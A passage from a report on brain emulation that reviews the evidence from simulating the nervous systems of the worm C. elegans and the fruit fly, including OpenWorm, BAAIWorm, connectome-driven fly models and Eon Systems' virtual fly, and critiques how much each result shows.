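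Some neurons track the worm's current movement, while others also reflect what it did recently. Certain neurons change which behaviour they represent when the worm's state changes, although their wiring presumably stays the same. A label such as "reversal neuron" would therefore be right only some of the time, and a modeller could not tell from a list of synapses when it was wrong. These recordings are correlational, so a neuron whose activity tracks a turn may help cause it or may only receive signals about it from other cells.

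In 2026 the same laboratory combined recordings with experiments that altered particular cells. Talya Kramer, Flavell and colleagues put worms in dishes with spots of attractive or unpleasant odours and recorded more than 100 neurons as the worms moved. According to Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns*, the team found that the worms timed their turns well and chose useful angles, although a worm's turns can look random.

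Ten neurons became active in a regular order as a worm reversed, turned and moved forward again. The activity of one of them, SAA, predicted which way the worm would turn. Another, RIM, released tyramine, a neuromodulator related to noradrenaline in humans. Removing tyramine from RIM largely disrupted both the sequence of activity and the worm's navigation.

A worm model with accurate synapses but no tyramine would therefore probably steer badly. Adding tyramine at a constant level might not help, because the worm seems to need it at a particular point in the turn.

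Learning is another difficulty. A worm can learn within a minute and remember for up to a day, according to *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity*. Averaging an atlas over many trials hides changes from learning, and a 40-minute recording is too short to follow the longer-lasting ones.

### Proposals to measure the whole worm

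*To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) argues that biologists should now measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. The paper treats each neuron as a function that turns the recent activity of other cells, and any activity of its own, into an output. The function would cover peptide signals as well as synaptic ones. Once researchers had a function for every neuron and muscle cell, they would combine the functions, attach a simulated body and check whether the result behaved like a worm under new conditions.

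They prefer stimulation to passive recording because many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour. They estimate that one experimental setup, running continuously, could test about 50,000 worms a year. That would be enough to cover all of the roughly 90,000 neuron pairs, and laboratories could run several setups in parallel.

Stimulating neurons one at a time can miss some effects, because a neuron may respond to two inputs together in a way that neither input alone would reveal. At the Princeton team's rate of one stimulation every 30 seconds, a setup running continuously could deliver about a million stimulations a year. That is enough to test each of the 45,451 possible pairs of the worm's 302 neurons about 23 times. But there are more than 4.5 million possible groups of three, and testing each group just once would take over four years. Researchers would have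 to select the useful combinations or rely on a model to predict the responses to the rest.

Haspel and colleagues propose combining data from many worms, since biologists can find the same named neurons in each. They accept that individuals differ and hope that data from enough worms will show how much. The result would be a model of a typical worm.

The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes a more demanding plan. Researchers would record and stimulate a living worm's neurons, then preserve the same animal and map its wiring and molecules, repeating this with many worms. They could do the mapping with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show much finer detail. The existing maps of wiring, gene activity and neural activity come from different animals, which makes it hard to tell whether an unusual response in one worm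 goes with an unusual synapse or an extra receptor.

Same-animal data matter especially for uploading, because working out a preserved neuron's behavior from its structure requires examples in which both are known. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes such datasets as exceptionally rare. They would be hard to collect even for the worm, because at one stimulation every 30 seconds, a 40-minute session allows 80 stimulations, too few to test each of the 188 head neurons once.

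Much of the equipment already exists, and some of the preparation has begun. *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data* (2024) puts recordings from different experiments into a common format, which should make it easier to train one model on all of them. Individual laboratories also have grants for parts of the work, but these are for separate projects on a much smaller scale than either proposal. The abstract of Leifer's 2026 talk *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure* lists support from the Keck and Simons foundations, and the US National Institutes of Health helped pay for the tyramine study. In September 2025, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still described measuring the whole worm as a proposal.

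The experiments so far suggest that the wiring constrains the worm's activity but is not enough to predict it. Creamer's model did much better with the real connectome than with a scrambled one, but it needed recordings from living worms to set its connection strengths. Those recordings could come from other worms because every worm has the same named neurons. Human neurons do not match one to one between people, so someone building an upload could not use recordings from other people in the same way.

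## Evidence from simulations of the worm

Researchers have been trying to build a working computer model of *C. elegans* since the early 1990s, and some of their virtual worms now crawl, turn and find food. How much that proves depends on where a model's parameter values came from, because researchers can adjust a model until it crawls even if its neurons don't work like a worm's.

### How a worm model works

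OpenWorm is an open-source project that has been building a virtual worm since 2011. One of its design documents, OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), gives the equations for the nervous system. The standard version treats each of the 302 neurons as a sphere five thousandths of a millimetre across, with the same voltage throughout. That voltage changes as currents flow in and out:

C × dV/dt = I_leak + I_K + I_Ca + I_syn + I_gap + I_ext

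V is the neuron's voltage and dV/dt is how fast it changes. C is the membrane's capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to shift the voltage. Each I is a current, counted here as positive if it raises the voltage:

- I_leak flows through channels that are always open.
- I_K flows through two kinds of potassium channel, one slow and one fast, which usually lower the voltage.
- I_Ca flows through calcium channels, which raise it.
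- I_syn comes from chemical synapses and I_gap from gap junctions.
- I_ext is any current the modeller injects, for example to stand in for a touch.

Most of the worm's neurons use graded signals, so a synapse in the model has to open by degrees:

I_syn = g × s × (E − V)

ds/dt = k × S((V_pre − V_th) / δ) × (1 − s) − s/τ

Here g is the synapse's maximum strength and s is the fraction of that strength in use, from 0 to 1. E is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the receiving neuron, so a high E makes the synapse excitatory and a low E makes it inhibitory. V_pre is the voltage of the sending neuron. S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and reaches one half when V_pre equals the threshold V_th. The parameter δ controls the steepness of the curve, k controls how fast the synapse opens, and τ controls how long it takes to fade.

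OpenWorm sets V_th to 0 millivolts and δ to 5. A sending neuron starts the simulation at −45 millivolts, where S is about 0.0001, so it transmits almost nothing. At −5 millivolts S is 0.27, and at +5 it is 0.73.

Gap junctions are simpler. Their current is a fixed conductance times the difference in voltage between the two cells.

Motor neurons then raise the calcium level in 96 muscle cells, and the program converts calcium into force. The project's 2018 overview, *OpenWorm*, describes a second program, Sibernetic, that calculates how the body moves through a fluid or gel. In a complete model, the movement would change what the worm senses, and those sensations would feed back into the neurons, which modellers call a closed loop.

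The numbers in OpenWorm's standard version come from several places:

| Part of the model | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Measured, from the 2019 connectome |
| Ion channels | Borrowed from a model of the worm's muscle cells, with the same four channels in every neuron |
| Strength of chemical synapses | Assumed to be 0.09 nanosiemens for all of them |
| Shape of each neuron | Simplified to a sphere |
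| Input to sensory neurons | Current chosen by the modeller |
| Later adjustments | Fitted by an automated search |

Biologists have recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels directly. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, OpenWorm has therefore had to infer some values from related channels in other species.

### Early models and the Lego robot

The first models dealt only with movement. Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published one in 1991. *Gait modulation in C. elegans*, by Boyle, Berri and Cohen, later described a model that generates bending through sensory feedback. A real worm swims in liquid, crawls on a dense gel and uses intermediate gaits in media between the two, and the model reproduced this whole range with one mechanism. Such models need only a small part of the nervous system.

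Attempts to simulate the whole worm went less well. The blogger Jeff Kaufman reviewed them in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011). Two projects from the late 1990s, one at the University of Oregon and one called the Perfect *C. elegans* Project, planned complete worms but apparently never finished them. Around 2004, a team at Hiroshima University produced a virtual worm that backed away from a poke on the head. The team did not know the strengths of the connections, so they used machine learning to find values that produced this behavior. Kaufman calls this step "kind of cheating". Because the values were chosen to make the worm back away, its doing so could not confirm that they were right.

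In 2014 a developer named Busbice used the worm's wiring to control a Lego robot. The website Science Alert reported that scientists had uploaded a worm's mind. Kaufman disagreed in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*. Each simulated neuron fired when its inputs exceeded a threshold in total, which is a poor model of the worm's neurons because they mostly use graded signals. As far as Kaufman could tell, every connection had a strength of either +1 or −1, and he could not work out how Busbice had chosen between them. The strengths did not come from any particular worm, and they never changed, so the robot could not learn.

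### Connecting the neurons to a body

OpenWorm began with a 2010 Twitter post by the engineer Giovanni Idili, whose New Year's resolution was to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, then a neuroscience student in San Diego, saw the post and helped him put a team together.

In 2018 the project demonstrated a 39-neuron circuit for crawling forward, made up of two command interneurons, 18 motor neurons that excite muscles and 19 that inhibit them. Waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do in a real worm. However, the modellers supplied the rhythm by sending regular pulses of current to two of the motor neurons and directly to the head muscles. They also added connections between neighbouring motor neurons to stand in for the worm's sense of its own bending. The demonstration is good evidence that a circuit wired this way can pass a wave along the body, but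 it doesn't show how the worm starts one.

Signals in OpenWorm's virtual worm also run only from neurons to body, so the neurons receive no signal when the worm bumps into something. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls this one-way flow a critical limitation, and the 2026 design document still treats feedback from the body as a future addition.

The same document sets targets for the model. The virtual worm should be recognisably crawling or swimming, and its speed and the wavelength, frequency and amplitude of its bending should be within 15% of values from real worms. The pattern of correlations between its neurons should also have a correlation above 0.5 with the pattern in the recordings by Randi and colleagues. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, so this target is modest. OpenWorm listed several of the scripts needed for these checks as possibly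 still to be written, including the one that compares the virtual worm's movements with those of real worms.

Under the project's stricter rules, contributors must write down a prediction based on the biology before they run a simulation, and they may not add synapses to improve the fit. The second rule matters because a modeller who could invent connections could match almost any recording.

### BAAIWorm

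A team led by Lei Ma at Peking University published BAAIWorm in December 2024. It reuses some of OpenWorm's work, including the shapes of the neurons, but runs in a closed loop. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, a summary from the university's National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes a simulation of all 302 neurons, but the 2025 report and OpenWorm's design document both give the number as 136, or 45% of the total.

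Each neuron in BAAIWorm has many compartments, all shorter than two thousandths of a millimetre, and the model includes 14 types of ion channel. The team fitted it in two stages:

1. They matched five neurons, including sensory, command and motor neurons, to patch-clamp recordings. The other neurons got their values from these five according to their function.
2. They had a computer adjust the connections until the simulated neurons tended to be active together in the same combinations as in calcium recordings of real worms.

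The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the mean squared error of the second fit as 0.076. The typical error for a pair of neurons was therefore about 0.28 (the square root of 0.076), on a correlation scale that runs from −1 to 1. The model matches fairly closely which neurons tend to be active together, but the fit does not cover what each neuron does from moment to moment. The team also did not strictly constrain the synapses to match the neurotransmitters that the real neurons use, so a synapse that excites in the worm could inhibit in the model.

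A real worm finds food by swinging its head from side to side and comparing the concentration of a chemical from one swing to the next. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* explains that, for salt, a pair of sensory neurons called ASE passes the result through interneurons to the neck's motor neurons, which bias the next bend.

BAAIWorm's virtual worm lives in a three-dimensional fluid with more food in some places than others. The food concentration around the worm affects its sensory neurons, the neural network drives 96 muscles, and the muscles bend a body made of 3,341 small tetrahedra. As the body moves, the concentration around it changes and the cycle repeats. The virtual worm zigzags towards the food much as a real one does. The team simplified the fluid physics so that the simulation could run in real time, at 30 frames per second.

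When the team then removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions from the model, activity across the whole network changed and the simulated worm moved forward less well. This confirms that the model's movement depends on its connections. It is weaker evidence about the real worm, because the team had tuned the network with every part in place, and removing parts from almost any tuned network will make it worse. A stricter test would be to predict the effect of killing one neuron and then kill that neuron in a living worm.

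BAAIWorm has produced only this one kind of behaviour, and its senses are much simpler than a worm's. It also has no neuropeptides. The 2025 report found no simulation of the worm that included them, although Randi and colleagues had shown that peptides carry some of the worm's fast signals.

### Models that leave the neurons untuned

Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, avoided some of the problems of tuning. Their basic model, built with a framework called modWorm, covers the 279 neurons of the 2011 wiring diagram. It has seven swappable parts, including one that feeds forces on the body back to the neurons. The team used general values from the biology instead of fitting the values of individual neurons or synapses to any behaviour. They assumed that glutamate and acetylcholine always excite and that GABA always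 inhibits.

The virtual worm crawled forward or backward when the team sent a steady current into neurons that biologists associate with those movements. A well-timed extra stimulus made it turn. Because nobody had tuned the neurons to produce these movements, they are better evidence that the wiring drives the worm's behavior than a crawl found by a computer search for settings that produce crawling.

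In another test, the team pushed a wave along the virtual body from outside. When the body followed the push, its postures differed from a real worm's by about 20%. When the team worked out the neural activity that would go with the wave and ran it forward through the nervous system, the error fell to 4.6% for forward movement and 3.6% for backward, which is within the normal range for real worms. The match was best when each wave lasted about two seconds. So the modelled nervous system tends to produce wormlike movement, at least once something else has supplied a wave.

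Kim and colleagues counted more than 50,000 possible versions of such a model, far too many to test, and several of them might fit the same data. This problem, called underdetermination, affects even something as simple as a worm's switching between forward and backward movement. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes one model in which the switches are random and another in which they come from chaotic but deterministic activity. Both reproduce the seemingly random switching of real worms, so matching behaviour is not enough to identify the mechanism behind it.

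### Predicting activity from recordings alone

Some modellers leave out the wiring. In *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks to predict a worm's neural activity two-thirds of a second ahead from its activity so far. They used recordings of 284 worms from eight experiments.

The team compared the networks with a simple rule that predicts nothing will change. Only the two recurrent types of network, which carry information forward from earlier moments, did better than this rule. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, did no better than the rule.

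The networks' predictions improved steadily with more data, and for the best type of network, each doubling of the data cut the error by about 36%. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the limit of useful prediction at about 20 seconds and estimates that extending it to two minutes would take recordings of roughly 8,400 worms, assuming the trend continues well beyond the existing data. The test was also easy in one respect, because the networks trained on the first half of each recording and predicted the second half. In the largest experiment, they had therefore already trained on data from every worm.

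Cohen and Dunkel (2026), in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, built a statistical model that uses recordings of just 12 neurons to describe how a worm bends as it moves forward, reverses and turns. The model can also work backward from a chosen path to predict neural activity that would steer a worm along it, though this still needs testing in living worms.

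By the 2008 roadmap's definitions, these are simulations, not emulations. They also suggest that lifelike crawling is an easy test for a virtual worm to pass. If 12 neurons are enough to describe how a worm crawls, a virtual worm might crawl well even if the other 290 are modeled badly.

### The argument from slow progress

Kaufman's 2011 review used the worm to estimate when people might be uploaded. He guessed that a worm simulation would take about ten more years, on top of the 15 already spent, and that a human would take about 100 times as much discovery and innovation:

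100 × (15 + 10) = 2,500 years

If early successes attracted ten times as much effort, the figure would fall to 250 years. He concluded that probably nobody would be uploaded this century. He left out improvements in computers and scanning because they seemed to be progressing anyway, and he acknowledged huge uncertainties. Both the 100 and the ten are guesses, so the result is only a rough illustration.

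David Dalrymple, then at MIT, was far more optimistic. He compared the connectome to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but not the component symbols. His project, Nemaload, was meant to supply the missing information by stimulating single neurons with light thousands of times and recording the effects. Software would choose each new stimulus. He expected to finish in two or three years and said he would be "Extremely Suprised" if the problem was still open in 2020.

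Dalrymple gave up Nemaload in 2012. In October 2021, a widely read forum post, "No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years", revisited Kaufman's review and the projects of that time. The argument goes that if no one had managed to emulate the worm's 302 neurons after so long, emulating the human brain's 86 billion must be hopeless.

The usual reply, for which there is good evidence, is that hardly anyone had tried and that those who did lacked the necessary measurements. In a remark quoted in the comments on *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, Dalrymple later wrote that with $1 million in seed funding he would not have had to cancel Nemaload when he did. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth told Kaufman in 2011 that David Hall, who runs an online atlas of the worm's anatomy, advised against simulating the worm at all because the data on its neurons were so limited. Larson accepted that the data were missing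 but disagreed with that advice, arguing that even an incomplete simulation would show biologists what to measure next.

Much better calcium sensors appeared only later, between 2013 and 2015, according to Asterisk. NeuroPAL followed in 2021. The Princeton team's atlas of stimulated neurons, which is close to what Dalrymple had wanted, came in 2023. An ordinary home computer can simulate the worm, so a lack of computing power does not explain the delay.

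The reply therefore explains the decade before 2021 well. There has been progress since then. BAAIWorm runs in a closed loop, and Creamer's model predicts most of the reproducible response to stimulation. But the pessimists were right that the problem was harder than the enthusiasts thought. Kaufman's own ten years have also passed, and no model yet reproduces more than a few of the worm's behaviours.

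Missing data also becomes a weaker excuse for failed models as researchers collect more of it. If someone funds measurements of the whole worm and the models still fail, that will be much stronger evidence against emulation than any result from the 2010s.

If emulating the worm took so long because nobody could measure its neurons, a human brain should be far harder to emulate. According to Asterisk, current microscopes can image living neurons to a depth of about three-quarters of a millimetre, which is enough for a worm or a young zebrafish but reaches only the surface of a human brain.

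### What uploading one worm would take

In 2014, Kaufman proposed a test to distinguish an upload of a particular worm from even a very good model of a typical one. Biologists would train two groups of worms to respond to a stimulus in opposite ways, then scan the worms and build a model of each. If each model responded as its original had learned to, the scans must have captured the memory.

A temperature that the worm has learned to associate with food would be a suitable stimulus. To make the test fair, the biologists should toss a coin to decide each worm's training. The modellers should not know the result of the toss or adjust a model after seeing how it behaves. With 20 worms, the chance of guessing every one correctly would be about one in a million.

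Kaufman also wanted the virtual worms to be able to learn something new. A model with fixed weights could pass the first part of the test by preserving an old memory, but it would fail this part. Asterisk adds that a good simulation should respond to pokes and flashes of light as the real animal would, and that its errors should not build up over time. Since the scan would destroy the worm, biologists would need to record plenty of its behaviour first.

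No project is known to have passed this test. OpenWorm gives every synapse the same strength, and BAAIWorm takes its values from recordings of various worms, so neither could contain what an individual worm had learned. *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis* (2025) describes a simulated worm that steers according to a remembered level of salt. But its body is a single point moving at constant speed, and it represents worms in general, not a particular worm that was trained and then scanned.

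## Evidence from running the wiring of a fly's brain

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but it is now the better animal for testing what wiring alone can do. Biologists have complete maps of its brain, and for many types of neuron they also know what the fly does when that type fires. A modeller can run the map on a computer, switch on one type of neuron and compare the result with a known behaviour.

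### Complete maps and familiar neurons

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, from a female, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the result, according to Patrick Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

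That map stops at the neck. More than 1,000 "descending" neurons carry signals from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn them into leg and wing movements. Two maps published in 2026 each cover the brain and cord of a single fly. One is of a female, and Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that it shows local circuits handling much of the control of walking and flight. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presents the other, which is of a male and has more than 166,000 neurons. With either map, a modeller can follow a path from a sensory neuron to a leg's motor neurons.

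Biologists learned what many fly neurons do by using optogenetics to activate one cell type at a time. A spike in the "giant fibre" makes a fly jump away from danger. A descending neuron called DNa02 turns a walking fly towards the side on which it is active. The motor neuron MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

Mineault notes that brains differ little from fly to fly and that learning shapes the function of the mammalian cortex much more than that of a fly's brain. Success with the fly's wiring is therefore only weak evidence that the same method would work for people.

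### The leaky integrate-and-fire rule

Most models of the whole fly brain use a very simple neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added, and spikes if the total gets high enough. The version in Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, has two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

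dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V_rest is its resting voltage, −52 millivolts. The variable g is the combined push from recent inputs, also in millivolts. T is 20 milliseconds and determines how slowly the voltage responds, and τ is 5 milliseconds and determines how quickly the push fades. When v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, returns to −52 and ignores all input for 2.2 milliseconds. Each neuron that it connects to then receives a push, 1.8 milliseconds after the spike:

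change in g = sign × number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites and −1 if it inhibits.

A resting neuron's voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to spike. The pushes from 25 synapses add up to about that much (25 × 0.275 millivolts), but they fade before the voltage can catch up, so a single spike must arrive through about 160 synapses to fire a resting neuron. Usually several neurons have to spike at nearly the same time to fire it.

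### Predicting what makes a fly feed

Shiu and his colleagues applied this rule to 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Software had predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter from the images, and the team treated GABA and glutamate as inhibitory and the rest as excitatory. They took every value from earlier work except the 0.275 millivolts, which they chose so that MN9 would fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, unlike its other predictions.

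Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. The model did less well at identifying the neurons required for feeding, finding three of the five known types.

The model also made some surprising predictions that turned out to be right. Biologists had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to weak salt. The model predicted that activating them would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from eating something very sweet. The team saw both effects when it activated these neurons with light in real flies.

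Another prediction concerned two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, which make 103 and 78 synapses onto the same grooming neuron. Those counts would probably lead one to expect both groups to activate it. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses did so strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same. The other group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit the grooming neuron, and silencing those three in the model removed the difference.

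The team tested 164 predictions and found that 91% were right. That figure slightly overstates how well the model predicts. Many of the predictions came from a screen in which the team activated 106 cell types and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, but only 14 types had any effect, so someone who answered "no effect" every time would have been right about 92. Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%. But the wiring clearly mattered, because when the team shuffled the connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 runs.

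The model may have gotten a cell type called Phantom wrong because its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, and inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. The model also got Usnea wrong, a cell type that probably relies on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The results also depend on guesses about which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

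### Training the missing numbers

Shiu's model gives every neuron the same electrical properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) kept the wiring fixed and had a computer search for the electrical properties.

They modelled the part of the visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The fly's eye repeats nearly the same circuit hundreds of times, so they pieced together one copy from partial maps and tiled it across the eye. They assumed that all neurons of a type share a resting voltage and a response time, and that all synapses from one type to another share a strength. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

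The team then trained the network on video clips, adjusting the 734 numbers until a second, smaller network could estimate motion in the scene from the first network's activity. The second network received activity from only one instant at a time, so the simulated neurons had to compare earlier and later images.

The training used no recordings from flies, but the results agreed with 26 published studies of real neurons. Taken together, the ten best trained networks correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types with known responses responds more to light or to dark. They also correctly identified the fly's main motion detectors, T4 and T5. Networks with the same wiring but random values predicted the responses to light and dark well but did poorly on the direction of motion.

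However, the wiring and the task together did not determine how the circuit works. The team trained 50 networks from the same connectome. In real flies, a neuron called T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the networks, but in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average task errors for these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the networks that matched real flies did better by about 1% at most. A recording from T4c would easily separate the three groups. This is another case of underdetermination, and it means that a copy could perform well in training while some of its neurons did the opposite of what they did in the original.

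### Testing the brain and nerve cord together

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues returned to the simpler approach and added a body. Their model has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses from the female brain-and-cord map. They used Shiu's equations without retuning any values.

Before connecting the body, they stimulated 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, using criteria they had written down for each test in advance. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target, lose most of that effect in a rewired control, and match a measure chosen to represent the real fly's behaviour. In the control, each neuron kept its number of connections and its sign but had random partners.

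| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed (7) | Sugar; bitter; approaching objects, through the visual neurons LPLC2 alone and through LPLC2 with LC4; the steering neurons DNa02 and PFL3; the grooming neuron DNg12 |
| Passed with conditions (4) | Giant fibre to the jump motor neuron, after the team added a connection; the steering neuron DNa01, only from the left and with background activity; the walking neuron DNp09, with background activity but the opposite effect; the backward-walking neuron MDN, because the model cannot show direction |
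| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs; LC4 alone at a low firing rate; LC16, for retreat; LC10a, for courtship |

Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input synapses, and those that supplied 0.03% or less did not. The 2% figure depends on the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, so it may not hold in real flies.

The giant fibre failed because it makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the jump motor neurons, and the connectome does not include the gap junctions that carry much of the signal in the animal. When the team added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the motor neuron responded, and at 208 it matched the giant fibre spike for spike.

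Two of the seven passes are less convincing than they look. Stimulating DNa02 or PFL3 met the criterion by increasing activity in the legs on the same side. But stronger strides on one side turn the virtual body away from that side, while a real fly turns towards the stimulated side. Real DNa02 neurons shorten the strides on their own side, which requires the legs to be active already. When the model had a little background activity, DNa02 did reduce activity on its own side, but the effect narrowly missed the team's threshold.

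The model also distinguished smells poorly. In a real fly, any one smell activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of a learning centre called the mushroom body. In the model, a smell activated 68% of them, and two different smells activated largely the same cells. Once the activity had started, it continued without any smell.

Minnick and colleagues traced this to a group of 105 neurons in the antennal lobe, the first stage of smell processing. These neurons and the cells that pass smell signals on excite each other. In the real fly, much of this excitation travels through electrical synapses, and inhibition is stronger than excitation overall. The team scaled this group's output to 0.15 of its original strength, which brought the share of active Kenyon cells to about 6%. They had set the target range beforehand, but the scaling factor was still fitted to measurements from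 real flies.

### Finding food in a virtual body

For the navigation tests, the team went back to the unscaled network and connected it to NeuroMechFly, a published physics simulation of a fly's body. Two fixed rules linked them. Smells and approaching objects set the firing rates of sensory neurons, and the firing of leg motor neurons set the size of each leg's strides. This loop repeated every 50 milliseconds.

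Twenty simulated flies, each with different random inputs, searched nine arenas for a total of 32 odor sources, some behind walls. They reached 95% of the sources. They reached 18% when their connections were rewired and 11% when the mushroom body was removed. A random walk at the same speed reached 7%.

The team also recorded the leg commands from every run and replayed them in a body that started facing 30 degrees to one side. With no sensation to correct its course, the fly reached 2% of the sources. Flies with working senses reached 94% from the same starting position. Any controller that steers by smell would probably fail without feedback, so this result confirms that the simulated fly was using its senses but gives little evidence of how closely its brain resembles a real one.

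The 95% is harder to interpret, because the team wrote the steering rule by hand. When the fly is attracted to a smell, the rule shortens the strides on the side where the smell is stronger:

stride = normal stride × (1 − 0.8 × |e| × v)

The value e comes directly from the difference in smell between the left and right sides of the head. The value v comes from the brain model. It is the activity of the mushroom body's "approach" output neurons minus that of its "avoidance" ones, divided by a constant. If e is 0.5 and v is 1, the strides on the side where the smell is stronger shrink to 60% of normal and the fly turns towards the smell. If v is negative, the strides on the other side shrink instead and the fly turns away.

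The simulated brain therefore affects how strongly the fly turns towards a smell, and whether it turns away, but it does not work out where the smell is. In a smaller arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body found none. When the team fixed v at 1.44 for these flies, they found all three every time, as intact flies did. Rewired flies with the same fixed value found 2.55 on average.

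So the comparison with rewired flies is good evidence that the real wiring carries smell signals to the approach neurons, since v averaged 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the rewired one. It is much weaker evidence that the wiring contains a fly's method of finding food. The team also set the scale of v using the intact network, which may have favoured the real wiring somewhat. NeuroMechFly's walking controller supplied the basic stepping pattern, and another hand-written rule steered the fly away from walls.

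The same model can learn, unlike the frozen-weight models. Minnick and colleagues added a plasticity rule that weakens certain connections from the Kenyon cells when a signal standing in for dopamine arrives. Before training, all 20 simulated flies went to the smell. After six training sessions of six seconds each, they turned away and none reached it.

In the unscaled network, though, the signal had the same effect without the smell because the Kenyon cells were active anyway, so the fly had not learned that a particular smell was bad. In the network with the rescaled synapses, flies that received the signal without the smell still went to the source, while those that received both avoided it. This reversal is about as close as any fly model has come to changing its preferences through experience, although the team imposed the dopamine signal from outside and chose the learning rule.

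### What Eon Systems showed

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. Its chief executive announced the work under the title *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) and called the result "a real uploaded animal".

The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. It describes the project as a combination of published parts: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and the NeuroMechFly body. Shiu himself worked on it. The loop has four steps and repeats every 15 milliseconds:

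1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, and "virtual dust" activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates the response of about 140,000 neurons.
3. The program reads a few selected neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, one called oDN1 sets forward speed, others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding.
4. Separate controllers move the body, which changes what the fly senses.

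For walking, the team slightly modified NeuroMechFly's existing controllers, which imitate how real flies walk. They chose by hand how strongly each selected neuron affects movement. The model has no nerve cord. Eon calls the visual activity in the video "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. Eon also says the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

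*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the demonstration, argues that a short script would have produced much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. That seems right, given how much the controllers do. The brain model might still be selecting actions the way a fly's brain does, but the video cannot show this. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that another team soon afterwards made a simulated worm's nervous system drive a fly's body.

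Andregg announced "91% behavior accuracy" for the virtual fly. This figure appears to come from Shiu's 2024 paper, which tested a brain model without a body, mostly on feeding, so it does not measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

Some of the criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and leads the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. In *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, Carboncopies asked for agreed definitions and tests of success.

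Andregg also predicted that a good enough human upload would be aligned, "with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". The simulated fly is not evidence for this, because it cannot form long-term memories and has no lasting wants such as hunger.

### The games of September 2026

Google Research helped to map the male fly and announced the finished map on 3 September 2026 in Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone*. Anyone could download the data, and within days programmers were connecting it to video games.

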